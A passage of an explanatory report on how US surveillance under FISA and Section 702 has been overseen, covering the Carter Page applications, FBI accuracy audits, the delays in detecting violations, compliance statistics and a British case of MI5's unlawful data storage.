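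These accounts are consistent with one another, but they may depend on the same few people who have read the opinion. The Brennan Center infers from the press reports that the Justice Department seemed to have approved of the FBI's second filter. If so, the overseers, who had missed the first filter, examined the second and decided that it fell outside the rules, and the court disagreed with them. The FBI audit office's view that "certain filtering" is not a query makes such a disagreement plausible, but does not show that it happened.

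The centre argues that if the NSA and the CIA had unrecorded search tools too, their published counts for 2025 are also incomplete. The oversight board's staff report came out sixteen days after the secret opinion, but its public version assesses the procedures that the court approved in 2025, so it does not settle whether the two agencies' counts are complete.

The dispute over releasing the opinion began during the debate on renewing Section 702. Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) reports that Wyden agreed to support the 45-day extension of 30 April after Cotton and Warner committed to seeking the opinion's release. They sent a letter requesting it to the Director of National Intelligence and the acting Attorney General on 1 May and expected publication by 15 May, according to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden. The request was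 not binding, the administration missed that date, and the opinion was still secret when the law expired in June.

Officials must review FISC opinions that contain significant legal interpretations and make them public within 180 days (The American Prospect, 2026). For this opinion, that period ended on 13 September 2026. The Cotton and Warner letter said that the law requires the review and that publication must protect intelligence sources and methods, so officials may redact the text. The government published the previous year's opinion after 178 days. An opinion about how several agencies' search tools work may need more redactions than that one. This could help explain a delay, but it would not by itself extend the deadline.

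On 24 September, Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that almost two weeks had passed since the deadline. In October, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff wrote to the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the Attorney General, Todd Blanche, accusing the administration of breaking the law. They asked for an explanation and the names of the officials responsible by 6 November, according to VPNLab.io. Laperruque (2026) argued in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that the government was withholding the opinion to hide its own misconduct. The dates show that the administration missed the deadline, but its motive is harder to establish.

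On 24 November the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, sued ODNI in the federal court in Washington. EPIC had requested the opinion in October under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, and says ODNI failed to respond. Rijo (2026) calculated in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* that the opinion was 72 days overdue when EPIC sued. It was still secret when he wrote on 28 November, while Congress was considering whether to restore Section 702.

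## What happened when each surveillance decision was approved individually

The failures of approved procedures prove little on their own, because judges who approved each decision might have let through just as many. Traditional FISA surveillance allows a comparison, since the same NSD lawyers present applications to the same court, but a judge rules on each target. Starting in 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general published detailed checks of what the FBI had told those judges.

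### The Carter Page applications

In 2016 the FBI was investigating whether members of Donald Trump's presidential campaign were coordinating with the Russian government. In October it obtained a FISA order to monitor Carter Page, who had advised the campaign, and it renewed the order three times in 2017. The surveillance lasted about eleven months. A different judge approved each of the four applications.

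The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) drew on more than a million documents and interviews with over 100 witnesses. It found seven significant inaccuracies and omissions in the first application. The FBI repeated all seven in the renewals and added ten more.

The FBI did not tell the court that another US agency had approved Page as an "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013, or that Page had told that agency about his meetings with Russian intelligence officers. The application cited his contact with one of those officers as evidence against him. When an NSD lawyer asked the FBI case agent about Page's relationship with the other agency, the agent replied that it was "dated" and outside the scope of the application, although that agency had already given the FBI the correct dates.

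The FBI relied entirely on reports by Christopher Steele for its claim that Page was working with Russia on the election. Steele was a paid informant, and a research firm had hired him to look into Trump's ties to Russia. The FBI told the court that Steele's earlier reporting had been "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings". The agent who handled Steele told the inspectors that most of that reporting had not been corroborated and that prosecutors had never used it in court. FBI rules required the agent to approve the description, but nobody had asked him. The FBI also did not tell the court about recorded conversations in which Page denied meeting the Russians Steele had named.

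More senior officials than usual read this application, and one of them pressed the FBI about Steele's possible political bias until the lawyers added a footnote on it. But the investigators had withheld the same facts from everyone above them, so the extra officials and the judges could assess only whether the stated facts were sufficient.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order Regarding Handling and Disposition of Information* (2020) credits the inspector general for much of what the court learned. By then the Justice Department had conceded that the last two applications to surveil Carter Page, "if not earlier" ones, had not established probable cause. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ finds two Carter Page FISA orders ‘not valid’* (2020) reported that the department considered those two authorisations "not valid". The inspector general found no documents or testimony showing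 that political bias had influenced the decision to seek the surveillance.

The need to persuade a judge did have some effect. The investigators first discussed a FISA order for Page in August 2016, but government lawyers thought the evidence was too weak. FBI lawyers also discouraged an application about another campaign adviser, George Papadopoulos. If the team could have approved its own surveillance, it might well have started monitoring Page in August. It went back to the lawyers on 19 September, the day it received Steele's reports. The need for a judge's approval therefore delayed a weak case by several weeks, but a judge then approved a stronger-looking one that rested partly on false statements.

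### Twenty-nine ordinary applications

The Page case was politically unusual, so the inspectors then examined other applications about Americans. They focused on the FBI's Woods procedures, its internal rules for checking facts before an application goes to the court. The FBI adopted them in April 2001, after the court raised concerns about errors in 75 counterterrorism applications. For each application, the case agent must assemble a "Woods File" with a document supporting every factual statement. The agent and a supervisor then sign a form confirming that they have checked each statement.

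Individual approval also depended on procedures, because the judge who decided whether the facts justified surveillance relied on the FBI to follow its own rules for getting those facts right.

The inspectors visited eight field offices and chose 29 applications from more than 700 that those offices had submitted over five years. *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (Horowitz, 2020) reported that the FBI could not find the original files for four of them and, in three of those cases, did not know whether a file had ever existed. The other 25 applications all contained statements that were unsupported, poorly supported or apparently wrong. The average was about 20 per application, and the range was from fewer than five to about 65.

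The findings were preliminary, and a missing document does not make a statement false. Michael Horowitz, the inspector general, did not assess whether any error mattered to the outcome or look for facts that the FBI had left out. His staff also chose the sample by judgement instead of at random, so the sample's error rate cannot be applied to all 3,399 applications about Americans in those five years.

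The FBI and NSD had already been finding similar problems. Horowitz reviewed 34 of their accuracy reports from the same offices, which covered 42 applications and listed about 390 problems in 39 of them. The offices had known in advance which applications the reviewers would examine and had time to gather documents. FBI headquarters had not studied the results for patterns. Some agents said they checked only the new facts when they renewed an order, which broke the FBI's rules and allowed old mistakes to pass from one application to the next.

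After the memorandum, the court told the government to determine which errors were material, meaning relevant to whether there was probable cause. FBI lawyers in the eight offices rechecked all 29 applications against every record they could find, and NSD judged the results. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021), the government's final count was 209 errors in 27 of the applications, about seven per application across the whole sample. The government classed four errors, in three applications, as material.

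| Kind of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 4 | The FBI reported support for a particular group, but its evidence showed support for a cause |
| Differs from the source document | 93 | The FBI said a target had returned from a country of concern, but the document named a country on another continent |
| Wrong date | 42 | The FBI dated a review of records four months too late |
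| Typing error | 38 | The FBI misquoted "I'll be ready" as "will be ready" |
| No supporting document | 17 | The FBI said an informant had heard something from the target's family, but its records did not show where the informant had heard it |
| Wrong source named | 15 | The FBI attributed an informant's report to public social media |

The inspectors counted another 209 statements that the file did not adequately support, though the FBI later found support elsewhere. When the FBI searched for Woods Files nationwide, it found that at least 183 were missing or incomplete, out of more than 7,000 applications between January 2015 and March 2020.

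### How much the errors mattered

In July 2020 the Department of Justice gave the court its main answer, the *Supplemental Response to the Court's Order Dated April 3, 2020*. NSD had first asked whether an error could have influenced the judge's finding of probable cause, and if so called it material. It then asked whether the remaining facts still justified the order. In one application, the FBI had said that a target sympathised with a particular terrorist group, when a witness had described growing sympathy for radical Muslim causes. The error was material because the judge had to decide whether the target was an agent of that group. But NSD thought the other evidence against the target was enough for the order to stand.

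At that point the department had found two material errors and 201 others. John Demers, the head of NSD, said in the Department of Justice's *Statement of Assistant Attorney General for National Security John C. Demers* that all 29 applications had shown probable cause and that the findings "should instill confidence" in the FBI's use of FISA. By the end of October the department had reported two more material errors but still thought that none of the orders was invalid.

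This defence has considerable merit. The FBI counted about 2,651 factual statements in the first 14 applications, so the 64 errors reported in them amount to 2.4 per cent. A commentary on Lawfare, a national security law website, described the 2021 findings as "mostly technical mistakes" that had not affected any ruling on an application.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General objected to this emphasis. An FBI press statement had mentioned misspellings and slightly wrong dates, but 124 of the 201 non-material errors were of other kinds. The inspectors thought such statements showed a tolerance for error that conflicted with the FBI's rule that applications be "scrupulously accurate". They also worried that staff would learn to treat a mistake as unimportant unless someone could show that a judge would have ruled differently without it.

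The review mainly checked whether the statements in an application had support, so it was also poorly suited to finding the kind of failure that had mattered most in the Page case. Several of the worst problems with the Page applications were facts that the FBI had left out. The Woods procedures do not check for omissions, and NSD began testing a sample of applications for them only in May 2020. The inspectors had also spent far more effort on Page than anyone spent on each of the 29 applications. The contrast between 17 significant errors in his case and four material errors in the 29 probably does show that his case was unusual, but some of the difference comes from that extra effort.

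NSD's regular reviews suggest that serious errors were uncommon but not confined to the Page case. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ review finds ‘material errors or omissions’ in 2019 FISA applications* reports that NSD found such errors or omissions in two applications in 30 reviews. The department again concluded that there had still been probable cause.

These rates cannot be compared with the FBI's error rates for Section 702 searches, because a wrong date among the nearly 200 factual statements in an application is a different kind of failure from a search that nobody should have run. The causes are easier to compare, because in both systems the court relied on what the government told it, about a person when it approved individual applications and about rules and equipment when it approved procedures. False statements about Page exposed him and the people he communicated with, while the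 NSA's false description of its internet records programme affected almost every record the programme collected for five years.

### Phone records after 2015

The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 applied individual approval to automated collection. It replaced the NSA's bulk collection of phone records with a system in which the phone companies kept the records and the FISC had to approve each search term, as it had for about six months in 2009. For each approved phone number, the NSA could obtain the records of everyone in contact with that number, and then the records of those people's contacts.

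Judges made few decisions under this system, but each one let the government collect a vast amount of data. In 2017 the government had orders for 40 targets and received more than 534 million call records, including duplicates, according to the intelligence agencies' yearly statistics. A judge could study the case against each target, but there were too many records for anyone to read and check that they belonged to the right people.

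In June 2018 the NSA announced that its analysts had noticed "technical irregularities" in data from phone companies, and that it had received some records it had no authority to have. Glenn Gerstell, then the agency's general counsel, explained how one mistake could lead to others. The NSA sent the numbers in the first set of results back to the companies to get the second set. If a company supplied a wrong number the first time, it looked like any other number, and the NSA's next request brought in the contacts of someone with no connection to the target.

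The NSA could not separate the lawful records from the rest, so in May 2018 it began deleting everything it had collected under the programme since 2015. It believed the cause had been fixed, but it found more unauthorised records later that year. In its report, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) describes several compliance and data problems that recurred despite the NSA's considerable efforts to fix them. The programme cost more than $100 million over three years, and by 2019 the NSA had stopped using it.

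The judges may have been right about every target. Their orders set out what a company should hand over, but computers at the company and the NSA determined what arrived. The companies had designed their records for their own business, and PCLOB points out that such records are difficult to use for intelligence. An application about one suspect's phone number gave a judge no reason to ask how a company's software compiled the records it sent. A judge who did ask would have needed somebody to test the output. The answer would have been the same for all 40 targets, so the question was better suited to a review of the whole system than to 40 separate hearings.

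### Whether the FBI should need a court order

The main proposal to bring individual approval into Section 702, backed by the Brennan Center and other civil liberties groups, would require the FBI to get a court order before reading Americans' messages that the government already holds. These groups argue that the government collects the messages without probable cause, by targeting foreigners, and should not then be able to search them for an American on its own staff's authority. Critics see such searches as a way around the Fourth Amendment, and say that approval by an FBI lawyer does not solve the problem because the lawyer works for the agency that wants the information.

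The government and the oversight board's staff object that requiring court orders would add work and delay, and that the FBI might miss warnings. Under traditional FISA, the government filed roughly 1,350 applications a year between 2015 and early 2020, each with a file of supporting documents. The FBI ran 7,413 searches for Americans in the year to November 2025. If every search needed an order, the court would face more than five times as many applications as it did then. Requiring an order only to read the messages would mean fewer applications, because many searches find nothing. In 2021 the FBI ran more than three million such searches, and neither requirement would have been workable at that volume.

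How much delay a warrant requirement causes depends partly on how Congress writes it. Congress could let the FBI search first in an emergency and seek court approval afterwards. FBI Director Kash Patel nevertheless told senators at his confirmation hearing that a warrant requirement "in real time" was incompatible with protecting Americans, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026).

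Changing the timetable would do less to answer the objection about lost warnings. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence argues that agencies often search for an American as the first step in assessing a threat, when they "may not have probable cause". The FBI also searches for possible victims of foreign hackers, and a victim has usually done nothing that would give a judge grounds for a warrant. A probable cause rule would prevent some of these searches altogether unless Congress made exceptions. Supporters of warrants can reply that the Fourth Amendment is meant to prevent some useful searches. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether searching lawfully collected messages for an American is a new intrusion or only a way of reading what the government already has.

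### United States v. Hasbajrami

A federal court in New York took the first view in February 2025. Authorities had arrested the defendant, a permanent resident named Agron Hasbajrami, in September 2011 as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years. The government disclosed only after the sentencing that some of its evidence came from earlier surveillance under Section 702. The court let him withdraw his plea but would not exclude the evidence, so he pleaded guilty again and kept his right to appeal.

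The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, ruled that the government could collect an American's messages with a foreign target without a warrant. But it held that searching the stored messages for information about an American was a separate event under the Fourth Amendment and had to be reasonable in itself. It relied partly on a Supreme Court ruling that police who lawfully seize a phone still generally need a warrant to look through it. The judges feared that the programme would resemble a "general warrant" if officials could search so many stored messages for information about anyone, without a reason to suspect them. They did not have enough facts to decide whether the searches about Hasbajrami were lawful, so they sent the case back to the lower court.

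The trial court then held that such searches presumptively require a warrant. The government relied on an exception for foreign intelligence, which applies only if the searches serve more than ordinary law enforcement and a warrant requirement would be likely to hinder the government in collecting urgent information. The court found the first condition met but not the second, because agents had run the searches over many months and the government could not explain how a warrant would have hindered them. It added that the searches would have been unreasonable even if the exception had applied.

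Hasbajrami gained little from the ruling that the searches were unconstitutional. The court still allowed the evidence because the agents had followed FISC-approved procedures in good faith, years before they could have known they needed a warrant. Approval of the procedures therefore protected the government's case.

The Congressional Research Service describes this as the first federal ruling to require a warrant for Section 702 searches. The FISC had found in 2024 that the government's procedures were consistent with the Fourth Amendment without requiring a warrant. In March 2026 the case was before the Second Circuit for a second time. If that court upholds the ruling, the FISC could still approve searches without warrants, but trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont could exclude the results.

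Some commentators who favour warrants think the ruling is too weak. They argue that because the court treated searches about Americans as generally serving national security, the government is free to claim urgency next time. Congress could write a narrower exception, and by March 2026 members had introduced at least three bills that would require a warrant for access to Americans' information.

### Which violations a judge could have stopped

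Requiring a judge's approval would probably have made the most difference to the FBI's searches before 2022. Whoever ran the batch job on campaign donors, for example, would have had little to put in an application. Even if judges had refused no requests, the work of writing one would have discouraged searches like that.

A warrant requirement would do less about the violations that auditors have found since. Of the 68 searches for Americans that failed the query standard in the year after RISAA, 50 involved typing errors or searches wider than a lawyer had approved, and an employee can make either mistake after a judge has signed an order. Only the other 18 rested on facts that were too weak, which a judge is meant to catch. These figures don't settle the argument over warrants, because they measure compliance with the present standard, and many of the searches that passed would presumably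 fail a probable cause test.

Warrants would also not have helped with the FBI's deletion error, which involved no search, or with the participants filter while the FBI did not regard it as a search tool. The FISC can deal better with faults like these when it reviews a whole programme, because it can ask how the equipment works and press the government to measure what the equipment does, as Judge Bates did in 2011.

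That kind of review still depends on someone comparing what the court was told with the underlying records. NSA staff did this for Bates by examining a sample of what the equipment had collected. In the Page case, inspectors read the FBI's files more than two years after the last of the four judges signed an order.

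## How long violations went unnoticed, and why

The errors in the Carter Page applications became public about three years after a judge signed the first order. Violations of approved procedures often lasted as long, and some lasted much longer. In the table, "repair" is the date the violation stopped or the court approved a fix, and "by" means on or before the date given.

| Case | Start | Discovery | Notice to the court | Repair | Publication | Longest lag |
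|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet records outside the approved categories | 2004 (day redacted) | 2009 (day redacted) | 2009 (day redacted) | Autumn 2009 | 2013 | Detection: about 5 years |
| NSA phone alert list | May 2006 | 9 January 2009 | 15 January 2009 | 24 January 2009 | 2013 | Detection: 2 years 7 months |
| Bundled messages in upstream collection | 2008 or earlier | Uncertain | 2 May 2011 | 30 November 2011 | 2013 | Detection and reporting together: over 2 years |
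| FBI searches without enough facts | Uncertain | About 2016 | By October 2018 | In stages, 2019 to 2024 | October 2019 | Probably repair: over 2½ years |
| Banned searches of upstream data | Early 2015 or before | By 7 January 2016 | 24 October 2016 | 26 April 2017 | 2017 | Uncertain; reporting took at least 9½ months |
| Phone records under the 2015 law | 2015 or later | By May 2018 | Uncertain | By 2019, when the NSA stopped using the programme | June 2018 | Uncertain; detection took up to 3 years |
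| Carter Page applications | October 2016 | By December 2019 | By December 2019 | Surveillance had ended in 2017 | December 2019 | Detection: up to 3 years |
| FBI participants filter | Between 2014 and December 2019 | August 2024 | By 17 September 2024 | February 2025 | By September 2025 | Detection: between 4½ and 10 years |
| FBI deletion error | November 2020 | By December 2024 | By December 2024 | Nearly complete by December 2024 | September 2025 | Uncertain; about 4 years in all |

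When detection, reporting and repair can be dated separately, detection usually took the longest. The NSA's alert list ran for 960 days before the Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD) learned what was on it. Reporting and repair then took a total of 15 days. A stricter deadline for telling the court would have saved less than a week.

The FBI's searches for Americans are the main exception. Auditors were finding improper searches from about 2016, and the court ruled on them in October 2018, but the FBI did not stop including Section 702 data in searches by default until the summer of 2021. The ruling had been public since 8 October 2019, according to the release date on the copy in The Intercept's *2018 FISC Ruling Shows How FBI Abused NSA Mass Surveillance Powers*.

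The table dates discovery to when somebody recognised a possible violation, even if staff already knew about the alert list or the participants filter. It is uncertain when the filter's violations began, because the software is older than some of the rules involved. The latest plausible start is December 2019, when the FBI's procedures began to require records of searches for Americans, according to ODNI's *28th Semiannual Assessment of Compliance with Procedures and Guidelines* (2025).

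### What made a violation visible

Auditors depend heavily on what a system records. When NSD audits the FBI's searches for Americans, it works from logs that show the search term, date, person searching and written reason, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The participants filter produced no such entry, so audits of the logs could not have found its use. Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme, testified that the government ran more than 13,000 known searches for Americans in 2024, and that the true number "may be much higher" because the FBI had not tracked them all.

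Good records did not guarantee that violations were noticed either. The alert list was a record, and the NSA could count the unapproved numbers on it within days once somebody asked. In the internet programme, almost every record the NSA collected contained evidence of the violation.

Logs also record what a person asked a system to do, which may differ from what the system did. NSD's lawyers noticed the filter only because they were watching FBI staff use it. ODNI writes that it and NSD have required agencies to demonstrate new or substantially revised systems to them before use. This should catch some faults early, but it would not cover an old function, such as the filter, when only the rules around it change.

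How often auditors visited mattered most for ordinary mistakes by staff. Before 2023, NSD gave priority to large FBI offices with many FISA investigations and audited some smaller ones only once every four years. It generally reviewed 90 days of searches on each visit, so an improper search on a random day in one of those smaller offices had roughly a 6 per cent chance of falling within the period examined. A repeated mistake was more likely to be caught, but it could continue for nearly four years before the next visit.

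Reported violations fell when audits were cut back during the pandemic, and much of the apparent improvement came from the reduced auditing. In the year to May 2021, there were only four audits of searches at FBI field offices, compared with 27 in 2019 and 29 in 2018, according to ExecutiveGov. NSD resumed its reviews of searches in February 2021, and ODNI attributes a significant number of the violations reported over the following year to searches made during the pandemic.

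The 180-day audit rule of April 2024, which NSD meets with weekly reviews, should considerably shorten the time it takes to detect bad searches. It would have done little about the alert list, because audits check actions against a rule, so they usually miss actions that everyone assumes the rule does not cover.

### How violations add up before discovery

If the error rate is steady and nobody corrects anything in the meantime, a simple product gives the number of violations that happen before discovery:

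violations = actions per day × violation rate × days of lag

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reported in March 2025 that 0.66 per cent of the audited searches for Americans had failed the query standard. A system that took 10,000 actions a day, broke its rules at that rate and went unchecked for 180 days would commit about 11,900 violations (10,000 × 0.0066 × 180). The FBI ran about 25 searches for Americans a day in the year after RISAA, so it would commit about 30 at the same rate and over the same period. A deadline for checking that is tolerable for the FBI could therefore be far too long for a faster system. Checking the faster system after a week instead would reduce its total to 462.

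The 180 days is a legal limit, so the average lag under weekly audits may be much shorter. The steady rate is a bigger simplification, because it suits scattered mistakes such as typing errors but not software faults, which can break the rule every time someone uses a particular function. On the alert list, about 89 per cent of the numbers lacked the required finding.

Auditors who cannot check everything can take a random sample. If a proportion *p* of actions break the rules, the chance that a sample of *n* actions contains at least one violation is:

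1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The chance that a single action is clean is (1 − *p*), so the chance that all *n* sampled actions are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 0.66 per cent of actions are violations, a sample of 350 has about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one, and a sample of 453 has a 95 per cent chance. The total number of actions hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so a very busy system does not need a much larger sample.

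Detecting rare violations reliably takes a large sample. In 2011, about one upstream transaction in 5,000 was a bundle containing a wholly domestic message. A sample of 350 transactions would have had only a 7 per cent chance of including one, and a 90 per cent chance would have required about 11,600 transactions. The NSA sampled 50,440, which was more than enough.

The formula also assumes that auditors sample at random and that the violations appear in the records they sample. NSD's older reviews did not sample the FBI's searches at random, because NSD chose which offices to visit. If a system never logs the actions that break the rules, *p* is zero in the logs, whatever its true value, and a sample of any size will find no violations.

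Even a sample full of violations helps only if the examiner recognises them. At two spot checks every 90 days, the NSA's lawyers should have examined the internet records around 40 times in about five years, but the checks didn't reveal the problem.

### What a targeting rate above 99.8 per cent measures

The government's best compliance figures concern its choice of targets. From June 2021 to November 2024, the NSA's targeting compliance rate was at least 99.82 per cent and the FBI's at least 99.96 per cent, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The figures come from the semiannual joint assessments that NSD and ODNI prepare for the court and Congress.

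The NSA's violation rate is the number of targeting violations found in a six-month period divided by the average daily number of accounts and phone numbers under surveillance. The violations include choosing the wrong account, stopping surveillance too late, documenting a decision badly and reporting a problem late. From December 2021 to May 2022, the rate was 0.10 per cent, or 99.90 per cent compliance.

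The published error rate divides mistakes by the average number of accounts under surveillance, not by the number of new choices. Suppose the NSA has 100,000 accounts under surveillance on an average day, adds 20,000 during the six months and makes 100 mistakes in choosing them. The published rate would be 0.1 per cent, although 0.5 per cent of the new choices were wrong. The government keeps the real numbers of accounts and new choices secret, so outsiders cannot calculate the second rate. The government's method is still reasonable in one respect, because the NSA has to keep checking old accounts as well as new ones, and surveillance that was lawful when it began can become a violation if the target travels to the United States.

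ODNI acknowledges that one violation can involve several accounts and that one action can produce many violations. The NSA's error rate reached 1.00 per cent in the six months to May 2018, mainly because one office misunderstood a targeting tool. In the other nine six-month periods from June 2017 to May 2022, the rate was between 0.05 and 0.28 per cent.

The board's staff conclude from these rates that the agencies are overwhelmingly not targeting Americans, even by mistake. The evidence for this is good. NSD reviews the paperwork for every account the NSA chooses, and in the six months to May 2022 mistaken choices involving Americans amounted to 0.004 per cent of the accounts under surveillance. But the rate leaves out violations of the rules on searching, keeping and sharing data after collection, which made up 28 per cent of the NSA's recorded violations in that period.

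An agency can report a high targeting compliance rate for years while a serious fault persists. The FBI's rate stayed at or above 99.96 per cent while its participants filter ran unrecorded searches and its deletion error kept tens of millions of items too long. Neither fault involved choosing targets. Similarly, the NSA could have chosen every upstream target correctly before 2011 while its equipment collected bundles of unrelated email. Even a fault in targeting cannot lower the rate until somebody finds it.

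A change in the number of searches reviewed can also make an improving record look worse. Between the second half of 2021 and the six months to May 2022, the number of FBI search violations in the main reviews fell from 81,289 to 994, yet the violation rate rose from 3.22 to 7.52 per cent. The earlier reviews had included nearly two million searches in large batches that followed the rules. Without batches of that size, the number reviewed fell from about 2.5 million to 13,223. ODNI read the lower count as a sign that the FBI's reforms were working, which is plausible, but neither the count nor the rate reliably shows whether compliance improved when the number of searches reviewed changes that much.

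The public sees these assessments late. ODNI released those for June 2020 to May 2021 on 29 September 2023 (ODNI 2023). It released the next two, covering the year to May 2022, on 16 January 2025, and warned that their figures predated RISAA (ODNI 2025). When Congress debated that law in April 2024, the newest public assessment covered a period ending just before the FBI changed its search default. Some more recent error rates were available in court opinions, and Congress had received a report in September 2022 on the violations of early that year.

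Much of the delay came before the government began to prepare a public version. The assessment for June to November 2022 was dated September 2024, nearly two years after the period ended, and ODNI (2025) released it ten months later, on 11 July 2025. ODNI says officials write these reports with publication in mind and do not redact them to hide violations or prevent embarrassment. Even so, outside researchers had to wait more than two and a half years to look for patterns in the figures.

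### The study of near-real-time monitoring

In RISAA, Congress looked for a way to shorten the detection lag at the FBI. It told ODNI to study, with the NSA and the FBI, whether better technology would allow near-real-time compliance monitoring in every FBI system that stores Section 702 data.

ODNI concluded in May 2025 that the FBI lacked the resources to introduce such technology within a year. This does not settle whether the FBI could do so over a longer period. Staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board recommend enough funding to overhaul the FBI's systems as part of the update planned for 2026. Meanwhile, the FBI's seven internal auditors review all its labelled searches for Americans every week, as NSD does separately. The auditors check only samples of the FBI's other searches.

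Faster monitoring can prevent more violations when the volume of activity is higher. In the example of 10,000 actions a day, cutting the lag from 180 days to one would reduce the violations before discovery from about 11,900 to 66. At the FBI's recent volume, the same change would prevent about 30 at most, and weekly audits may already prevent many of those. Monitoring could be more valuable for catching a large improper batch before staff read the results. But it would have missed the participants filter if it had relied on the same logs as the auditors.

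## Who reported the violations and who did not

Even if monitoring caught every violation, it would help the FISC only if someone reported the results to the court. The court usually hears from the government alone and has no inspectors inside the agencies, so the government has a special duty to be honest with it, including about the government's own mistakes.

### The duty to tell the court

People under secret surveillance cannot expose the government's errors in court, as each side can in an ordinary lawsuit, so the government has to tell the judge about facts that weaken its own case. Lawyers call this the duty of candour. In December 2019, after the inspector general's report on Carter Page, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court wrote that the FBI's conduct had been "antithetical to the heightened duty of candor". The court added that it could not ensure that surveillance had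 a sufficient factual basis without complete and accurate information. It gave the government until 10 January 2020 to explain in a sworn statement what it was doing about the problem.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Rules of Procedure* (2010) spell out part of this duty. The government must "immediately inform the Judge" in writing if it discovers that it misstated or omitted an important fact, or that an agency went beyond what the court approved or broke the law. Each notice must explain what happened, what the government will change and what it will do with any information it obtained as a result. Under another rule, before the government first asks to use a new surveillance technique, it must submit a memorandum explaining how the technique works and what legal issues it raises.

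The duty to correct begins only when the government discovers a problem. The NSA staff who knew in 2006 what was on the phone alert list did not think they had broken a rule, so they would have seen nothing to correct. The requirement to correct "immediately" is also vague. In 2017 the government partly blamed a late notice on its work on a remedy, but the court rejected that excuse.

Some deadlines inside the government are more exact. The NSA, for example, has five business days to report that a target is an American or is inside the United States, and it must stop collecting from that person's accounts without delay. Its report goes to NSD and to two offices under the Director of National Intelligence. The deadline does not cover the next stage, in which NSD works out whether anyone broke the rules and, if so, reports to the court.

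### The NSA's late notices in 2024

On 27 August 2024 the NSA began moving its compliance reports to a new computer system. From June to August it had sent 63 late notices under the five-day rule, concerning about 22 targets. From September to November it sent 889, concerning about 231 targets, with an average delay of about 11 business days. In 828 of the 889 cases, either somebody had used a monitored account inside the United States, or the NSA could not resolve conflicting information about the target's location. In the other 61, the target had turned out to be American.

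The figures come from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's March 2025 opinion. The opinion also gives the government's view that the change did little damage, because NSA staff could still make reports and the new system did not cause more targeting mistakes or make the agency slower to stop surveillance. If the government is right, the main effect was that NSD found out late. That still matters because NSD cannot question an NSA decision it does not know about, and some of those decisions may have been wrong.

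The agency's new tool for reporting violations made it miss its reporting deadlines. NSD sent the court a preliminary notice of the problem on 19 November, twelve weeks after the changeover began, and a month later the government was still investigating the cause. The court ordered updates every 90 days from June 2025, with a timetable for fixing the delays. Anyone who counted only the notices that arrived on time could have mistaken the backlog for better compliance.

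### Who found the violations

Government employees found most of the main American violations, but often not the employees responsible for the system at fault.

| Finder | Violation | How the finder came across it |
|---|---|---|
| The agency | Internet records outside the approved categories | NSA lawyers discovered it in 2009, weeks after a full review had missed it |
| The agency | Unauthorised phone records under the 2015 law | NSA analysts noticed irregularities in the data |
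| NSD | The NSA's phone alert list | Someone from the NSA explained the list at a briefing |
| NSD | FBI searches without enough facts | Auditors reviewed samples of searches |
| NSD | The FBI's participants filter | Lawyers watched FBI staff use the system |
| Inspector general | Banned searches of upstream data | The NSA's inspector general examined three months of searches |
| Inspector general | Errors in the Carter Page applications | The Justice Department's inspector general read the FBI's files |

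It is less clear who found two other violations. The government told the court in 2011 about the bundled messages in upstream collection and later reported the FBI's deletion error.

NSD found two of its three cases by listening to or watching the people who used a system, and the third through regular audits. Audits were very important for FBI searches, though. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that those problems came to light only because of oversight. NSD officials told the Inspector General's office that the FBI's own audit office did not have enough expertise to take over identifying violations and reporting them to the court.

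None of the main violations seems to have first come to light through a judge's question. The court's rules let a judge demand any information and take sworn testimony, but a judge has to know there is something to ask about. Judges' questions did reveal the extent of some known problems. Judge Walton's orders in 2009 led to reviews that found many more violations, and Judge Bates's doubts in 2011 led the NSA to count the domestic messages in its bundles. But when Judge Kollar-Kotelly asked exactly the right question about the NSA's internet records, the Defense Department gave a false answer that stood for about five years.

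### MI5's unlawful data storage

In those American cases, the people who should have reported a violation often did not recognise it. In Britain, staff at MI5, the domestic security service, recorded serious doubts about the lawfulness of its data storage for years before MI5 told its outside overseer. Two campaign groups took the matter to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about the intelligence services. The Tribunal's *Liberty and Privacy International v Security Service* (2023) uses MI5's internal papers to establish who knew what and when.

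MI5 intercepts communications under warrants from the Home Secretary. Since 2018 a judge, called a Judicial Commissioner, has also had to approve each warrant. The law requires MI5 to limit who can see and copy the material it collects, and to destroy the material when there is no longer a lawful reason to keep it. The Home Secretary and the judges considered warrants separately, but both relied on the same assumption that MI5's computers met these requirements. This resembles the weakness of the FBI's Woods procedures, except that one false assumption could affect years of warrants.

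The main computer system, identified in the published judgment only as a "technology environment", received interim approval in 2010 although it lacked policies on how staff should use and manage it. The gap between what MI5 wrote internally and what it told others widened over the next eight years.

| Date | Inside MI5 | What MI5 told its overseers |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | A minute recorded that MI5 kept a "vast amount" of unneeded data and did not apply its deletion policy to much of what it held | MI5 briefed the interception commissioner on deletion, and he found a good level of compliance |
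| January 2016 | A paper identified data in "ungoverned spaces" | MI5 did not notify the commissioner |
| March 2017 | A paper warned that MI5 could not assure outsiders that it was handling information lawfully | The Home Office learned of a "very high" risk of breaking the law, with few details |
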